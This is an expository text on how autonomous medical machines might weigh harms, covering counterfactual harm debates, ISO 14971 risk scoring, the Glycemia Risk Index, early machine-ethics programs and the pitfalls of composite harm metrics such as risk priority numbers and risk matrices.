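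Sometimes the bounds are enough to make a decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a useful treatment a gain of u_g and a harmful one a loss of u_l. If u_l is larger, the utilities are asymmetric, and causing a death counts for more than failing to prevent one. Leaving aside the cost of treatment, the treatment is worth giving if

s₁ − s₀ ≥ (u_l / u_g − 1) × share harmed

For survival, the ratio u_l / u_g equals 1 + λ. In the disease example, the left side is 0.3 and the share harmed is at most 0.2, so the treatment is worth giving if the ratio is at most 2.5. Above 2.5, the answer depends on the exact share harmed, which the trial cannot measure.

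Ben-Michael and colleagues handle this by choosing rules that limit the worst possible loss relative to some other policy, such as never treating. They applied the method to right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors thread a tube into the artery that leads to the lungs. Their data covered 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure. The procedure seemed to raise the 30-day death rate by an average of 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. They varied u_l from half of u_g to twice u_g and learned a new rule for each value.

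The rules ranged from catheterising almost nobody to catheterising almost everybody. The most restrictive rules would deny a useful procedure to at most 25% of patients, and the most permissive would harm at most 30%. The true figures could be far lower. Because the patients were not randomised, even the estimated average effect depends on how well the analysis adjusted for differences between those who had the procedure and those who did not. The comparison policy also matters, much as the baseline does in the bleeding example. In a simple illustration, rules judged against a policy of never treating left many patients untreated whom a rule based on the true share harmed would have treated.

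### Is causing a death worse than failing to prevent one?

Ben-Michael and colleagues argue for asymmetric utilities from the Hippocratic principle and the trolley problem, in which a driver can kill one person to avoid killing five. Many people feel that killing is worse than letting die, and a utility that depends only on who survives cannot represent that difference.

The opposing view is that medicine should compare treatments by their average results (interventionist harm). Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, warn that when the outcome is death, the policy that is best by the counterfactual measure will in general result in more deaths. The improved treatment 2 is an example, because a high enough λ leads to choosing a treatment with more deaths instead. Sarvet and Stensrud also quote the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who call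 the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who defend counterfactual methods in medicine, objected strongly to the suggestion that a rational decision maker could ignore counterfactuals. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud analysed Mueller and Pearl's examples and derived a general result that approaches with and without counterfactuals always agree about harm. Supporters and opponents of counterfactuals would therefore make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

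The two approaches disagree about how to weight gains and losses. When the outcome is survival and the weights are equal, they agree, because the share of patients saved minus the share killed equals the difference in survival rates, which a trial can measure. With unequal weights, the weighted difference no longer equals the difference in survival rates, and the two approaches can recommend different treatments.

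Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show how unequal weights can give an absurd answer. A player has to pull the trigger of a gun that kills one time in six, but may switch to one that kills one time in seven. Suppose that being killed by the switch counts twice as much as being saved by it. If the two guns are independent, the switch saves the player with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and kills the player with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The switch then scores

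0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

and the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil want to keep the asymmetry but apply it to each person's chance of survival instead of the final outcome. Switching raises everyone's chance from 5/6 to 6/7, so it harms nobody, and it scores 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. But they don't think this is right for every problem with the same numbers. Suppose one snakebite antidote fails in the sixth of people with a certain genetic condition, and another fails in the seventh with a different, unrelated condition. Switching antidotes would save more people, but it would also kill particular people whom the old antidote would have saved. They think it could make sense to give more weight to the people harmed in that case.

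The robot in the bleeding case could be in either situation. If the surgeon is late only because of bad luck, such as a delayed lift, every patient has an expected severity of 5 under WITHDRAW and 12 under CLAMP. Withdrawing then harms nobody relative to clamping, and WITHDRAW ranks first at every λ even with CLAMP as the baseline. But if the surgeon is too late only for patients who bleed unusually fast, the case is more like the snakebite, and the threshold of 1.6 applies again. The robot's designers would need to know both how often patients die while waiting and why.

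*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) rejects the charge that asymmetric utilities are irrational. The standard test of rationality is the set of axioms from von Neumann and Morgenstern. One of them is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Koch and colleagues prove that expected counterfactual utility satisfies the axioms if preferences cover both what happened and what would have happened under each option. It violates them only if preferences rank the actual outcomes alone.

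They also criticise Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy. There are many ways to extend a utility from outcomes to chances, and an equally valid one gives −1/21 again. With only two options and under mild conditions, the remedy also makes the same recommendation as some ordinary utility. The asymmetry it was meant to preserve then has no effect, as happened with the robot when the surgeon's lateness was pure luck.

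Koch and colleagues have a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but a coherent rule can still lead to more deaths, and they leave the choice of utility to the decision maker. They also show that a trial can fully determine an expected counterfactual utility only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. With two options, any such utility gives the same ranking as some ordinary utility, so a preference about harm either makes no difference to the decision or depends on something that a trial cannot always reveal. With three or more options, even a utility of this kind can lead to choices that no ordinary utility would produce.

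### Three treatments for tuberculosis

A third option also creates a new problem. Sawant and Stensrud demonstrate it with the invented tuberculosis example mentioned earlier. There are six possible outcomes, from worst to best:

1. death within a year;
2. tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics;
3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics;
4. latent tuberculosis, which may become active later;
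5. a cure with side effects;
6. a cure without side effects.

The patient starts with latent tuberculosis and can have no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics.

| Treatment | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | Death (1) with probability 1/6; latent tuberculosis (4) with probability 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Resistance to strong antibiotics (2) with probability 1/2; cure with side effects (5) with probability 1/2 |
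| Weak antibiotics | Resistance to weak antibiotics (3) with probability 5/6; cure without side effects (6) with probability 1/6 |

The decision rule is to switch to a new treatment if at least as many patients would gain as lose. Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients, all of whom do better than with no treatment. The other half end up with resistant disease, which is an improvement only for those who would have died. Since at most 1/6 would have died, between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients gain from strong antibiotics, so switching satisfies the rule.

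Weak antibiotics are better for the half of patients who would have developed resistance to strong ones. They are also better for anyone who would have been cured either way, because they have no side effects. Again, between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients gain, so switching is correct under the rule.

Compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics help only patients who would otherwise have died or who get the cure without side effects. Each of these groups is 1/6 of the total, so at most 1/3 of patients gain and at least 2/3 lose. The rule therefore requires going back to no treatment, which means that following it one comparison at a time leads in a circle.

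This happens because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. Sawant and Stensrud built the example to make the problem as clear as possible, but the circle does not depend on a finely tuned assumption about how the outcomes are linked. It disappears only if the patients who do worst on one treatment are exactly those who do best on another.

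Giving harm extra weight does not solve the problem. If a loss counts more than twice as much as a gain, the rule rejects strong antibiotics even though they prevent every death within the year. If it counts between one and two times as much, the bounds are too wide to give an answer.

The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues does better here because it accounts for the size of each gain and loss. If the current treatment is always the baseline, a new treatment can replace it only if it has a higher expected utility, so a series of switches can never lead back to the original treatment. But if the six outcomes have utilities of 1 to 6, all three treatments have an expected utility of 3.5, and with any positive λ the rule keeps whichever one is already in use.

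Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking treatments by expected utility, which is the same as minimising interventionist harm and cannot produce a circular ranking. But they use two more sets of numbers to show that the ranking depends on the utilities.

| Utilities of outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.17 | 6 | 5 |
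| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.67 | 5 | 5.83 |

The second set puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and the third set reverses the order. All three sets rank the outcomes in the same order. They differ only in how much better one outcome is than another, and suitable numbers could produce any ranking of the three treatments. Expected utility makes the choice consistent, but someone still has to decide how bad latent tuberculosis is compared with a drug-resistant infection.

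Koch and colleagues reply that the circle comes from treating one choice among three treatments as three separate choices between two. If a single counterfactual utility covers all three treatments, the ranking is always consistent. The drawback is that the order of two treatments can then depend on the third. For a surgical robot, adding or removing the option to call a surgeon could change whether it ranks clamping above cauterising, even if it does neither.

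### Penalising harm over a course of treatment

Many devices make a long series of decisions about the same patient, each affecting the next. Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions that earn a high total reward over time. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the harm penalty to this setting. In a small example with four patients and two rounds of treatment, giving everyone surgery in both rounds produces the best total outcome, 30, but it is the worse choice for the patient half of the time. Using surgery only in the first round lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

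The software first uses past treatment records to estimate, for each action, the probability that a patient in that condition would have done better with a reference action. It multiplies this harm rate by a penalty, β, and subtracts the result from the recorded outcome. It then applies a standard learning algorithm to the adjusted records. The harm rate reflects how likely a loss is but not how large, so it has the same weakness as the rule in the tuberculosis example. A variant penalises the expected size of the loss instead.

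To estimate the harm rate, the software has to assume something about how a patient's outcomes under two actions are related. The main version assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ (rho), which gives

harm rate = Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

Here r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, r′ and σ′ are the same for the reference action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The records can supply everything except ρ. If the chosen action is better by 1 unit on average and both standard deviations are 2, the harm rate is about 36% when ρ is 0, 31% when ρ is 0.5, and zero when ρ is 1. The paper recommends trying a range of values for ρ.

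In simulations, where both outcomes are known, the method did the least harm of the four policies compared and had the second-best outcomes. Another test used HIV treatment records for 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. A policy trained without the penalty had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With the penalty, the harm rate fell to between 6.5% and 13%, depending on β and ρ, and the average outcome fell to between 4.90 and 5.70. The penalty greatly reduced estimated harm, but at the two higher settings of β it also lowered the average outcome by 13% to 19%, a much worse trade-off than in the aripiprazole experiment.

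The HIV test is also a weak check on the assumption about ρ. It used values of 0, 0.5 and 1. Under the formula, the harm rate of the unpenalised policy should change with ρ, but the reported rate is 26.8% for all three. The evaluation may have used a single value of ρ throughout.

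## How is a projected-harm score made?

The calculations so far used severities and probabilities that someone supplied, and those in the bleeding example were fictitious. A working machine needs real values before it acts.

A projected-harm score is a single number that represents the harm an option is likely to do. Designers produce it in six steps. They list the hazards, predict what could happen under each option, choose how far ahead to look, assign probabilities, assign severity weights and combine the results. They do most of this long before the machine is used on a patient, so a mistake at any step can affect every decision it makes.

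### Listing the hazards

Manufacturers already do much of this work under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. ISO confirmed the third edition, *Medical devices* (2019), in March 2025. That edition defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. A scalpel's edge is a hazard, the edge beside an artery is a hazardous situation, and the cut is the harm. Risk, as before, combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

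The standard defines harm as injury or damage, without mentioning any default action or alternative. In practice, this is close to measuring harm against a baseline of no injury, because an injury counts as harm even if every other option would have caused a worse one.

*Medical Devices* (2023), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of ISO's guidance on the standard, notes that some treatments are hazardous even when everything works. Its examples include the shock from a defibrillator and the heat used to cauterise a wound. The hazard list for a machine with only harmful options needs to include these intended injuries as well as faults.

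Leaving a hazard off the list gives it a score of zero, and no later step can correct that. If the designers of the surgical robot forgot that heat can injure nearby structures, the expected harm of CAUTERISE would fall from 7.8 to 1.8, and CAUTERISE would replace WITHDRAW as the lowest-scoring option.

ISO 14971 excludes decisions about using a device in a particular clinical procedure, which an autonomous machine makes every time it acts. ISO notes that only a qualified practitioner who knows the patient's condition or wishes can make some of these decisions. The standard also sets no acceptable level of risk, so each manufacturer has to write its own criteria.

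### Predicting outcomes and choosing a time horizon

The designers then work out the possible outcomes of each option. Trials are the best source for average results, but the patients in a trial may differ from the one being treated. A model of the patient can simulate every option, including ones nobody has tried, but its predictions depend on its assumptions, as in the aripiprazole calculation.

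No list of outcomes is complete. For weighing benefits against risks, guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards suggests focusing on each option's most likely, best and worst outcomes. This keeps the work manageable but can leave out moderate injuries that are common as a group, though each is unlikely.

The time horizon alone can decide the result. Low blood glucose is mainly an immediate danger, while high glucose does much of its damage over years. An insulin pump with a two-hour horizon would count most of the harm from a low and almost none from a high, so it would tend to give too little insulin. A surgical robot with a ten-minute horizon might assign no harm to CLAMP, because tissue takes longer than that to die.

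### Assigning probabilities

The guidance splits the probability of harm into two parts. P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P₂ is the probability that the situation then leads to a given harm. Its worked example is a live wire under the cover of a device. The insulation cracks with probability 0.01. The damaged insulation then falls off, someone turns the device on, and the user removes the cover, each with probability 0.1. This gives

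P₁ = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000

A user who is exposed to the wire may touch it, with three possible results:

| Harm | P₂ | P₁ × P₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | 0.1 | 1 in 1 million |
| Burn | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million |
| Death | 0.001 | 1 in 100 million |

Multiplying the four probabilities is correct only if the events are independent. Suppose the damaged wire makes the device misbehave, and the user takes off the cover to see why. The last probability is then close to 1 instead of 0.1, and every figure in the right-hand column is almost ten times too low.

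A probability also needs a unit, such as per use, per device or per hour. An insulin pump that adjusted its dose every five minutes would make about 105,000 decisions a year. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious episode of low blood sugar, the patient could expect about one episode a year.

The numbers can come from past designs, simulations, experiments, reliability estimates, reports on devices already in use, or expert judgment. The guidance recommends combining several of these and using expert judgment alone only when the other sources are unavailable or insufficient. When data are scarce, it recommends a rough category such as "medium" over a precise but very uncertain figure.

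The probability of a software failure is especially hard to estimate. A worn part fails at random, at a rate that engineers can often measure, but a programming error causes a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs occurs and otherwise stays hidden. There is no agreed way to estimate how often that will happen. For an autonomous machine, the chance that the software will misread the patient may be one of the most important probabilities and one of the hardest to estimate.

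If only one of P₁ and P₂ is unknown, the guidance allows a manufacturer to set it to 1. If there is no way to estimate the probability of harm, the manufacturer should judge the risk by severity alone. Both rules are cautious for deciding whether one device is safe enough, but not necessarily when a machine has to choose between harms. If nobody knows how often the surgeon arrives too late, any of the three options can come out best. Setting that probability to 1 gives WITHDRAW a score of 100 and makes CAUTERISE the best option. Judging all three options by their worst severity makes CLAMP the best, and guessing 5% makes WITHDRAW the best.

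### Assigning severity weights

The guidance leaves manufacturers to define their own severity levels, and gives this example of a five-level scale:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |
| Minor | Temporary injury that needs no medical or surgical intervention |
| Serious | Injury that needs medical or surgical intervention |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or irreversible injury |
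| Catastrophic | Death |

These levels rank injuries but do not measure how much worse one is than another, so calculating expected harm also requires severity weights. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and using those numbers as weights can make death count for too little. In the bleeding example, CLAMP would score 4 for permanent tissue damage. CAUTERISE would score 2 nine times in ten and 4 one time in ten, for an average of 2.2. WITHDRAW would score 5 one time in twenty, for an average of 0.25. The options rank in the same order as before, but a robot using these weights would choose WITHDRAW until the chance of death reached 44%, compared with 7.8% under the original weights, because death now counts as only two and a half times as bad as a trivial burn.

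Better weights have to come from people. Clinicians can compare injuries because they have seen many patients with each one, but they have usually not lived with the results themselves. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) notes that outsiders often underestimate the quality of life of people with disabilities. A panel of experts could therefore rate a disabling injury as too severe compared with death.

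Patients can state their own preferences, which vary a good deal. One may accept a shorter life to avoid pain while another would not. But an unconscious patient cannot state a preference, and one recorded years earlier may no longer hold. Averaging many patients' answers provides weights for the harms when a patient's current preferences are unknown, but some patients would reject those weights.

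### Combining the numbers

The simplest way to combine the results is to calculate each option's expected harm. Manufacturers often use a risk matrix instead, which is a grid of severity levels against probability levels. The matrix is useful for finding risks that need attention but poorly suited to choosing between options. In one example from the guidance, the highest of five probability levels covers all probabilities of 1 in 1,000 or more. If those are probabilities per use, the 5% risk of death under WITHDRAW, the 10% risk of a heat injury under CAUTERISE and the certain damage from CLAMP all fall into that level.

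The guidance also warns against simply adding up a device's individual risks to get its overall risk, because the harms differ in kind and some probabilities are much less certain than others. But researchers have built scores that put different harms on one scale.

### The Glycemia Risk Index

One such score is used for people with diabetes, many of whom wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that takes a reading every few minutes. A standard report reduces two weeks of readings to seven statistics, such as the average glucose and the percentage of time in the target range. In *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*, Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2023) wanted one number that would match how experienced clinicians judge the whole record.

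Researchers collected 14-day glucose records from 225 adults who used insulin and asked 330 clinicians on six continents to rank the records from best to worst, five at a time. Each record appeared in 22 of these groups of five, so each clinician ranked three groups on average. The researchers gave no instructions on how to weigh low glucose against high. They averaged each record's ranks and converted the result to a percentile, with 0 as the best and 100 as the worst.

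The next task was to predict the percentile from the seven statistics. These fell into two clusters, one related to low glucose and one to high glucose, and many of them carried nearly the same information. Klonoff and colleagues kept four, all percentages of time:

- very low: below 54 mg/dL;
- low: from 54 to just under 70 mg/dL;
- high: above 180 and up to 250 mg/dL;
- very high: above 250 mg/dL.

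They then fitted a linear regression, which finds the weights that bring a sum of the four percentages closest to the clinicians' percentiles. The ratios between the weights gave two components:

low-glucose component = very low + 0.8 × low

high-glucose component = very high + 0.5 × high

A second regression gave the components weights of 3.0 and 1.6. Multiplying these out produces the index:

GRI = 3.0 × very low + 2.4 × low + 1.6 × very high + 0.8 × high

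Any result above 100 counts as 100. For a patient who spends 5% of the time very low, 10% low, 15% very high and 20% high, the index is 15 + 24 + 24 + 16 = 79.

The weights show the trade-offs the clinicians were making, perhaps without realising it. An hour below 54 mg/dL counts as much as three and three-quarter hours between 180 and 250. In one hypothetical case from the paper, a change of treatment greatly reduces the patient's low glucose and improves the index from 90 to 75, even though time in the target range falls from 46% to 40%.

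The index has a correlation of 0.95 with the clinicians' judgments. It accounts for about 90% of the variation in their percentiles, compared with 82% for time in range alone. The typical error is about 9 points, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between two patients means little.

The index score reflects how a record compares with the others in the study, because the regression was fitted to predict a percentile. A record that rises from 20 to 40 passes about as many others as one that rises from 60 to 80, but the two increases may not represent the same amount of added harm. Klonoff and colleagues say the index's most important limitation is that it is based on clinicians' rankings and not on patients' outcomes. A later review, *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, calls for more studies of how well the index predicts long-term complications.

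Researchers have adopted the index anyway. *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index* uses it as an outcome in a trial of glucose monitoring. *Association of the Glycemia Risk Index With Glycemic Metrics and Sensor Usage* applies it to 147 children in Saudi Arabia, although Klonoff and colleagues had said it would not be applicable to children until it was validated for them. In that study the index correlated with time in range at −0.94, but this is weak support for the index because both numbers are calculated from the same glucose readings.

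### From a record to a projection

The Glycemia Risk Index is calculated from two weeks of past glucose readings. To choose a dose with it, a pump would need a model that predicts the index's four percentages under each option.

Suppose a pump can keep its current rate overnight or reduce it. (These numbers are invented.) If it keeps the rate, the patient stays in the target range nine nights in ten. On the tenth, glucose is very low for 10% of the night and low for another 10%, which gives an index of 30 + 24 = 54. The expected score is 5.4. If the pump reduces the rate, glucose is high for 8% of every night, and the score is 6.4.

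Keeping the rate has slightly lower projected harm. If the chance of a bad night were 12% instead of 10%, keeping the rate would have an expected score of about 6.5, and reducing it would be better. The weights came from 330 clinicians, but the decision depends on whether a model can distinguish a 10% risk from a 12% risk.

The formula also leaves out some information a clinician would want. Thirty minutes at 50 mg/dL adds as much to the index as thirty minutes at 30 mg/dL, although 30 mg/dL is much more dangerous. A low during sleep also counts the same as one at lunch.

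### Early scores for machine ethics

Researchers in machine ethics were trying to score medical choices two decades ago. They wanted to know whether an action was right, and harm is only one part of that.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called JEREMY, which applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each person affected by an action, the user chose one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure, scored from 2 to −2, and one of three likelihoods, scored as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplied the two numbers, added the products for everyone affected and recommended the action with the highest total.

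This is the same arithmetic as expected harm, but on a much coarser scale. In the bleeding example, a user might enter CLAMP as somewhat displeasurable and very likely, for a score of −0.8. The serious risks of CAUTERISE and WITHDRAW would both be entered as very displeasurable and not very likely, so each option would score −0.4. The program would rate them equally right because it cannot distinguish a 10% chance of an injury from a 5% chance of death.

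The Andersons and Armen gave up on a single total because it could justify violating one person's rights for the benefit of others. Their next program, MedEthEx, advised on what a health worker should do when a competent adult refuses treatment. The worker could accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action received a score for three duties: nonmaleficence, beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy. For nonmaleficence, the scores meant the following:

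- −2: the action will likely cause severe harm that could have been prevented;
- −1: it will likely cause some preventable harm;
- 0: it is not likely to cause or prevent harm;
- +1: it will likely prevent some harm;
- +2: it will likely prevent severe harm.

MedEthEx did not add up the scores, possibly because doing so would have contradicted the ethicists' answer in one of its training cases. In that case, a patient refuses, for long-standing religious reasons, an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a life-threatening infection. Accepting the refusal scores −2 for nonmaleficence and +2 for autonomy, a total of 0. Trying again to persuade the patient scores −1 for autonomy and, if it is likely to succeed, +2 for nonmaleficence, a total of +1. Addition favours trying again, and including beneficence would not change that, since the antibiotic would benefit the patient. The ethicists,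 however, judged that the refusal should be accepted because the patient's decision was fully autonomous.

The program instead learned a rule from four of the 18 possible cases. Hooker and Kim report in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* that, under this rule, a health worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. They object to building such rules on ethicists' intuitions, which they consider unreliable.

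A more basic fault for a machine choosing between harms is that the scale includes the word "likely" in each definition, so it doesn't score probability separately from severity. WITHDRAW, with its 5% chance of death, is not likely to cause harm and would apparently score 0. ISO's guidance avoids this problem by keeping probability out of its severity levels.

In METHAD, the clinical-ethics adviser built by Meier and colleagues, the user enters how much a treatment might lengthen or shorten the patient's life and how it might change their quality of life, then separately enters how likely each effect is. Other inputs cover the patient's outlook without treatment, willingness to take risks, ability to make decisions, and preference between a longer life and a better one. The 20 inputs feed into a small network with adjustable connection weights, which produces a number from 0 (strongly against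 the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

Meier and colleagues set the weights with a learning algorithm and 69 cases, mostly from medical ethics textbooks. Where a textbook gave no answer, their own ethics team decided what a hospital ethics committee would most likely recommend. METHAD's answers matched the human ones in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. Early versions scored treatment 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists did when competent patients had refused it. The researchers corrected this by adding more cases in which autonomy was decisive.

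The 75% agreement rate is encouraging for such a small set of cases, but it measures agreement with a committee's likely opinion, not whether patients would be harmed less. METHAD was also a proof of concept for giving advice and had no control over treatment.

### How researchers score AI agents now

More recent work builds the score into an agent's training or testing. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a version of Google's Gemini model to conduct medical consultations with simulated patients. An automated rater scored each consultation on six qualities, including diagnostic accuracy and the quality of the treatment plan. Safety-critical mistakes carried separate penalties. The scores directly shaped the model's later behaviour.

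On new simulated cases, the training raised the average rating for management from 3.98 to 4.52 out of 5. When the simulated patients behaved in difficult or misleading ways, the trained agent missed 31% fewer red flags, meaning signs of a dangerous condition. A count of missed red flags leaves out the opposite error, such as sending a healthy patient to hospital, so it is useful only alongside a measure of whether the treatment plan was appropriate. The simulated patient is also a language model, and its responses may differ from those of a sick person.

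*HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) scores robots controlled by language models on ten chores in a simulated hospital, including counting surgical instruments and moving insulin to a working fridge. The test checks the simulation for 36 "harm events", each with a stated threshold, rather than asking a rater for an opinion. In the instrument-counting chore, for example, one event occurs if the robot comes within 30 cm of a person and closes the gap by more than 5 mm through its own movement, not the person's.

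Fixed thresholds make the scoring repeatable and remove the rater's judgment from each run, though someone still had to choose the 30 cm threshold. Jena and colleagues describe the events as "simulator proxies and not injuries", and the robots never touch a patient. The published results cover 15 of 60 planned runs and do not yet include an analysis of the harm events. The test also does not weight events by severity. Leaving a fridge door open and moving too close to a person both end the run, so the test does not indicate which one a robot should avoid when it can avoid only one.

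## What goes wrong when several harms become one number?

If each harm event had a severity weight, a hospital robot could compare leaving a fridge open with moving too close to a person by adding up the weights under each option and choosing the lower total. A composite harm metric is a number that combines different kinds of harm in this way. The Glycemia Risk Index and expected harm are examples, and hospitals and clinical trials have used others for decades. Some faults in these metrics come from bad arithmetic that designers can avoid, but others affect any number that combines several harms.

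### Opposite problems with the same score

The Glycemia Risk Index, which Klonoff and colleagues fitted to clinicians' rankings of glucose records, gives 15 points both to a patient who spends 5% of the time below 54 mg/dL (5 × 3.0) and to one who spends 18.75% of the time between 180 and 250 mg/dL (18.75 × 0.8). The first patient has dangerously low glucose for 72 minutes a day and could have a seizure. The second has moderately high glucose for four and a half hours a day, which is much less urgent. Although their scores are the same, the first patient probably needs less insulin and the second probably needs more.

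This problem is usually called masking. Klonoff and colleagues show it with two real patients. One scored 76 and had no low glucose. The other scored 75, but had very low glucose 8% of the time and low glucose another 7%.

A combined score can hide a harm across a whole group of patients. Among the 147 Saudi children in *Association of the Glycemia Risk Index With Glycemic Metrics and Sensor Usage*, those with a worse index tended to spend slightly less time below 70 mg/dL (a correlation of −0.24). These children had little low glucose, so the index mainly reflected high glucose. A clinic that used it to find the children most at risk of lows would have done slightly worse than choosing at random. *Development of a three-dimensional scoring model* describes a similar fault in other overall glucose scores, which track time in range well but miss the risk of lows.

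Masking matters less when choosing an option than when reviewing a record. A pump that compares two doses has already predicted the low and high glucose under each one, so it can determine which way to adjust without the index. If the weights are right, two doses with the same score are equally bad. But a nurse who checks the pump's log and sees only the index could miss that a patient has low glucose every night.

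### Multiplying ranks

Many hospitals look for risks with a method called failure mode and effects analysis. A team maps a process, lists the ways it can fail and scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect in time. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and usually deals with the highest numbers first.

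A failure scored 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detectability has a risk priority number of 36, the product of the three scores, and so does a failure scored 3, 4 and 3. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, object that such scores only rank failures, so multiplying them is meaningless. A severity of 9 need not be three times as bad as a severity of 3. If a hospital relabelled its top two severity levels, 9 and 10, as 50 and 100, the levels would keep their order, but the first failure's risk priority number would rise to 200 while the second's stayed at 36.

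There are 24 ways to get a risk priority number of 60, some with a severity of 10 and others with a severity of 1. When the researchers asked two similar teams in one organisation to analyse the same topic, the teams drew similar maps of the process but listed different failures and produced very different numbers. Dean Franklin and colleagues would keep the mapping, which helps staff understand each other's work, but stop using the numbers to set priorities. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a page from a software vendor, the car industry's newer handbook replaces the multiplication with a lookup table that combines the three ratings, so that low scores elsewhere cannot cancel a high severity.

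Risk matrices, the grids of severity levels against probability levels, also work with ranks. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that they can rank hazards worse than chance. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the proof with a grid that has only two levels on each side. A hazard with high frequency and high severity is a high risk, one that is low on both is a low risk, and anything else is a medium risk. Now suppose that more severe hazards are rarer, so that frequency = 0.75 − severity, and that "high" means above 0.5 on either scale. Three such hazards look like this:

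| Severity | Frequency | Severity × frequency | Rating in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Along this line, every hazard rated low has a product of at least 0.125, and every hazard rated medium has a product below 0.125. So whenever two hazards have different ratings, the matrix ranks them in the wrong order, while a coin toss would rank half of such pairs correctly on average.

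The proof requires frequency to fall as severity rises, which Vatanpour and colleagues think is common because people work hardest to prevent the worst events. They looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, but the infections the matrix rated low-risk still had lower risk than those it rated medium-risk. Errors appeared only after the researchers added invented hazards that fitted the overall trend. The data gave more support to Cox's complaint about poor resolution, since the low-risk category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

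Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a matrix should "inform, but not drive" decisions. That is sensible advice for a committee, but a matrix built into a controller's decision rule does drive its decisions. Better matrices are possible. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a coherent way to build public warnings from probabilistic forecasts of a hazard's severity. But a machine that has such forecasts can calculate expected harm directly and doesn't need a matrix.

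### Common mild harms and rare grave ones

Genuine probabilities and severities avoid these errors, but multiplying them still allows frequent mild harm to count as much as rare grave harm. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a metric of this kind for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as changing a customer's booking. A language model checks each task for broken rules and grades every violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0) in severity. If a task has several violations, only the worst one counts. Then

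risk = share of tasks with a violation × average severity in those tasks

and the safety score is 1 minus the risk. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 40% of its tasks has a risk of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 10% of its tasks has a risk of 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10. Both have a safety score of 0.90, though few hospitals would consider them equally safe.

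Rabanser and colleagues also report the two factors separately, which distinguishes these agents but can mislead in another way. Suppose an agent commits low-severity violations in 40% of tasks and high-severity ones in another 10%. Its average severity is (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1.0) ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. If its developers eliminate all the low-severity violations, the agent becomes safer, but its average severity rises to 1.0.

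The blood data contain a more extreme trade between severity and frequency. Vatanpour and colleagues gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, which multiply to 0.1. They gave the Epstein-Barr virus, which most donors carried, a severity of 100 and a frequency of 0.9, which multiply to 90. By this measure, the risk from Epstein-Barr was 900 times the risk from HIV.

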